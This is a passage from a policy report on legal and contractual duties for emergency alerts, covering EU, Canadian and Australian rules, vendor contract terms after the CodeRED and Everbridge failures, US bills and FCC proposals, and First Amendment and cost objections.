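The EU's main duty is in Article 110 of the European Electronic Communications Code. Since June 2022, member states that have a public-warning system must ensure that mobile carriers ("providers of mobile number-based interpersonal communications services") transmit the warnings. A country may use another method, such as an app, only if it works as well, including for visitors. That is hard for an app to achieve, because few tourists will have installed it. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the code with a new regulation, the Digital Networks Act, so the wording may change.

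Article 110 doesn't cover Facebook or ChatGPT. The EU's Digital Services Act has crisis rules for platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health across the EU or a large part of it, the Commission can require these companies to assess whether their services are making the crisis worse and to act if they are. Each company chooses its own measures.

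This power suits a long emergency in which platforms are spreading dangerous rumours. It would do little for a village with an hour to evacuate, because the threat would be too local and the procedure too slow. The act also provides for crisis protocols, under which platforms could agree in advance to display official information prominently. These could help sooner, but joining them is voluntary.

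Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator has required broadcasters to carry emergency alerts since 2015 and mobile carriers to do so since April 2018. Canadians cannot turn off the most urgent alerts on their phones, whereas Americans can turn off all but national alerts. Canada's Online News Act, in force since December 2023, binds only platforms that carry news, so Meta could avoid it by blocking news on Facebook, including newspaper stories about evacuations.

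Australia tightened its rules after a failed upgrade at the phone company Optus on 18 September 2025 stopped hundreds of calls from reaching Triple Zero, the national emergency number. Authorities linked the failure to at least two deaths. Since November 2025, telecommunications companies have had to tell the regulator and emergency services about relevant outages as they happen. Parliament also gave a new official, the Triple Zero Custodian, the power to demand information from the companies.

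These Australian rules cover calls for help, not public warnings, but officials need the same outage information for both. If a carrier immediately tells emergency managers that a valley has no service, they can send deputies to warn people there instead of waiting for them to respond to a phone alert. Maui County claims it lacked this kind of information in 2023.

### Contract terms that would have helped

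A county can ask for protections that the law does not provide. The table compares four of them with earlier failures.

| Contract term | Where it would have mattered | What it could have changed | What it would not have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone call within an hour of any failure or break-in | CodeRED, 2025: Habersham County discovered the outage through a routine test | Staff could have set up a substitute about a week earlier | The outage itself |
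| Daily backups, with proof every three months that the vendor can restore them | CodeRED, 2025: the usable backup was seven months old | People who had signed up since March would not have had to register again | The theft of residents' data |
| A monthly copy of the contact list in a format other products can read | CodeRED, 2025: customers changing vendors had to rebuild or transfer their lists | A new vendor could have started calling residents sooner | Lost access to IPAWS |
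| No suspension during a declared emergency | Twitter, 2023: the limit on automated posts would have run out in the worst storms | An exemption could have kept posts going | Technical failures and government orders |

The first term would probably have helped most for the least money. A clause could require the vendor to phone the county's duty officer, because the vendor could meet a looser requirement by emailing someone who is away. The clause would also help the county keep its promise to FEMA, since staff cannot report a break-in until the vendor tells them about it.

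Evidence that a backup works matters more than the promise of one. Fort Bend County's agreement lists Everbridge's software as running in two Amazon regions, northern Virginia and northern California. The California region could have kept the software working when the Virginia region failed in October 2025, but only if Everbridge could switch to it quickly. The county could ask to watch Everbridge rehearse the switch. If the county keeps its own copy of the contact list, that copy needs protection too, because each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

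A ban on suspension is harder to write well because a vendor must be able to shut down a system that an attacker controls, even during a fire. Otherwise, the attacker could use it to send false evacuation orders. The clause could allow such shutdowns but bar suspension over an unpaid bill, an exceeded quota or a contract dispute. Such a ban would not have prevented the Weather Service's translation gap in April 2025, but an automatic 90-day contract extension would have kept translations going while managers settled the renewal.

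These terms have little effect unless the contract includes a remedy for breaking them. Cloud companies often compensate customers for failures with a credit on their next bill. Cascade County's cancelled CodeRED contract cost about $843 a month, so a 10 percent credit would have been $84, too little to persuade a vendor to buy better backups. The customer's right to leave without penalty and take its data would give the vendor a stronger incentive.

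A small county may have no power to negotiate these terms, but its state often does. Nebraska, for example, supplied CodeRED to Stanton County, so the state was in a better position to demand terms on the county's behalf. States could also publish model clauses for counties that buy their own software.

### Proposals in Washington

Most of the bills before Congress would pay for better alerting or encourage it. They would put few new duties on companies.

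| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mystic Alerts Act | Make mobile providers declare whether they will send wireless alerts by satellite | The House passed it in April 2026; a Senate version followed in July |
| REACT Act | Authorise $30 million a year for testing, training and public education | Sent to a House committee in September 2025 |
| SIREN Act | Let states spend unused federal broadband money on sirens and alert technology | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
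| Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act | Require a federal audit of how well alerts work in weather emergencies, among other changes | Introduced in the House in 2025 |

The Mystic Alerts Act is named after Camp Mystic, the girls' camp that the Guadalupe River flooded in July 2025. *Cornyn, Ossoff Introduce Mystic Alerts Act* (Office of Sen. John Cornyn, 2026) argues that satellites could deliver alerts when a disaster has damaged equipment on the ground. But the House text (U.S. Congress, *Mystic Alerts Act*) would let providers decline to take part, as the WARN Act does. The bill also wouldn't have ensured that someone was awake to write Kerr County's own alert, and the campers had no phones with them.

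The REACT Act comes closer to addressing the causes of the worst recent failures because it would fund practice for local officials. According to Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Improve Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2025), it would also improve coordination. Thirty million dollars split evenly among some 2,000 alerting authorities would give each $15,000, which could pay for a serious exercise but not another employee. The SIREN Act, described in Office of Sen. John Cornyn's *Cornyn Introduces Bill to Bolster Flood Response, Natural Disaster Infrastructure in Texas* (2026), would suit counties that need equipment more than training.

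The FCC has its own proposals, which were open for public comment until late September 2026, according to Southeast ADA Center's *FCC Sets Comment Dates for Proposed Modernization of Alerting Systems* (2026). One would give every alert a universal identification number, which could stop phones from repeating old alerts as they did in Los Angeles. Another would require broadcasters' equipment to authenticate each alert before airing it.

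The most ambitious idea is to require more companies to carry alerts. Streaming accounted for 40.3 percent of American television viewing in June 2024, and NewscastStudio's *FCC plans ‘ground up’ review of Emergency Alert System* (2025) notes that streaming is outside the Emergency Alert System. In 2025 the FCC asked about streaming services, social media, game consoles and smart speakers, and about whether manufacturers should build devices that receive alerts directly. The National Association of Broadcasters (2025) supports considering an expansion to other media. It has an interest in expansion because its members compete with streaming services that don't bear the same costs, but the gap in coverage is real, and none of the main proposals the FCC listed in June 2026 would close it.

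Christian suggests that AI assistants relay official alerts without changing their substance. This would be voluntary, but a law could require it of the largest assistants. The simplest such law would make them check the official feed whenever a user asks about danger in a particular place.

### Objections to stronger duties

In the United States, a company could argue that a duty to display alerts is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The Supreme Court upheld a law in 1997 that made cable companies carry local television stations. In 2024, however, it wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform's choice and arrangement of posts can be protected expression. A rule about ranking news would therefore be hard to defend in court. A rule requiring platforms to show a tornado warning, labelled as the government's, for an hour to people in the tornado's path would interfere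 much less with a platform's own message. It would have a better chance of being upheld, but no court has tested such a rule.

Officials could also misuse the power to put a message at the top of every feed, either for political advantage or to discourage people from attending a protest. The order against Anthropic's models, which a judge found to be unlawful retaliation, is a reason to take this risk seriously. Congress could limit the duty to authenticated alerts about immediate physical danger, and require each alert to expire and be recorded publicly. It could also deny officials any power to remove other people's posts. These limits would reduce the risk of misuse but not eliminate it, because someone would still have to judge what counts as an emergency.

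Small organisations worry most about cost. Native Public Media, which represents tribal stations, told the FCC that its members lacked the money and expertise for the security work proposed in 2022. The agency replied that poorly protected small stations attract attackers, and settled on three basic measures for everyone. A duty to show alerts could exempt small companies through a size threshold like the EU's. The expense should be modest for the largest platforms, since Google, Apple and Microsoft already relay official alerts voluntarily.

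Companies may also withdraw a service rather than comply, as Meta did with news in Canada. But they would have much less to gain from dropping a whole service to avoid showing official alerts, which are free to carry. The Online News Act would have made Meta pay publishers, possibly a great deal.

Alerting vendors are more likely to withdraw. A small firm might stop selling to counties if certification cost more than those sales brought in, and its customers would move to a larger vendor. FEMA could limit these withdrawals by paying for the tests and giving vendors time to fix the faults it finds.
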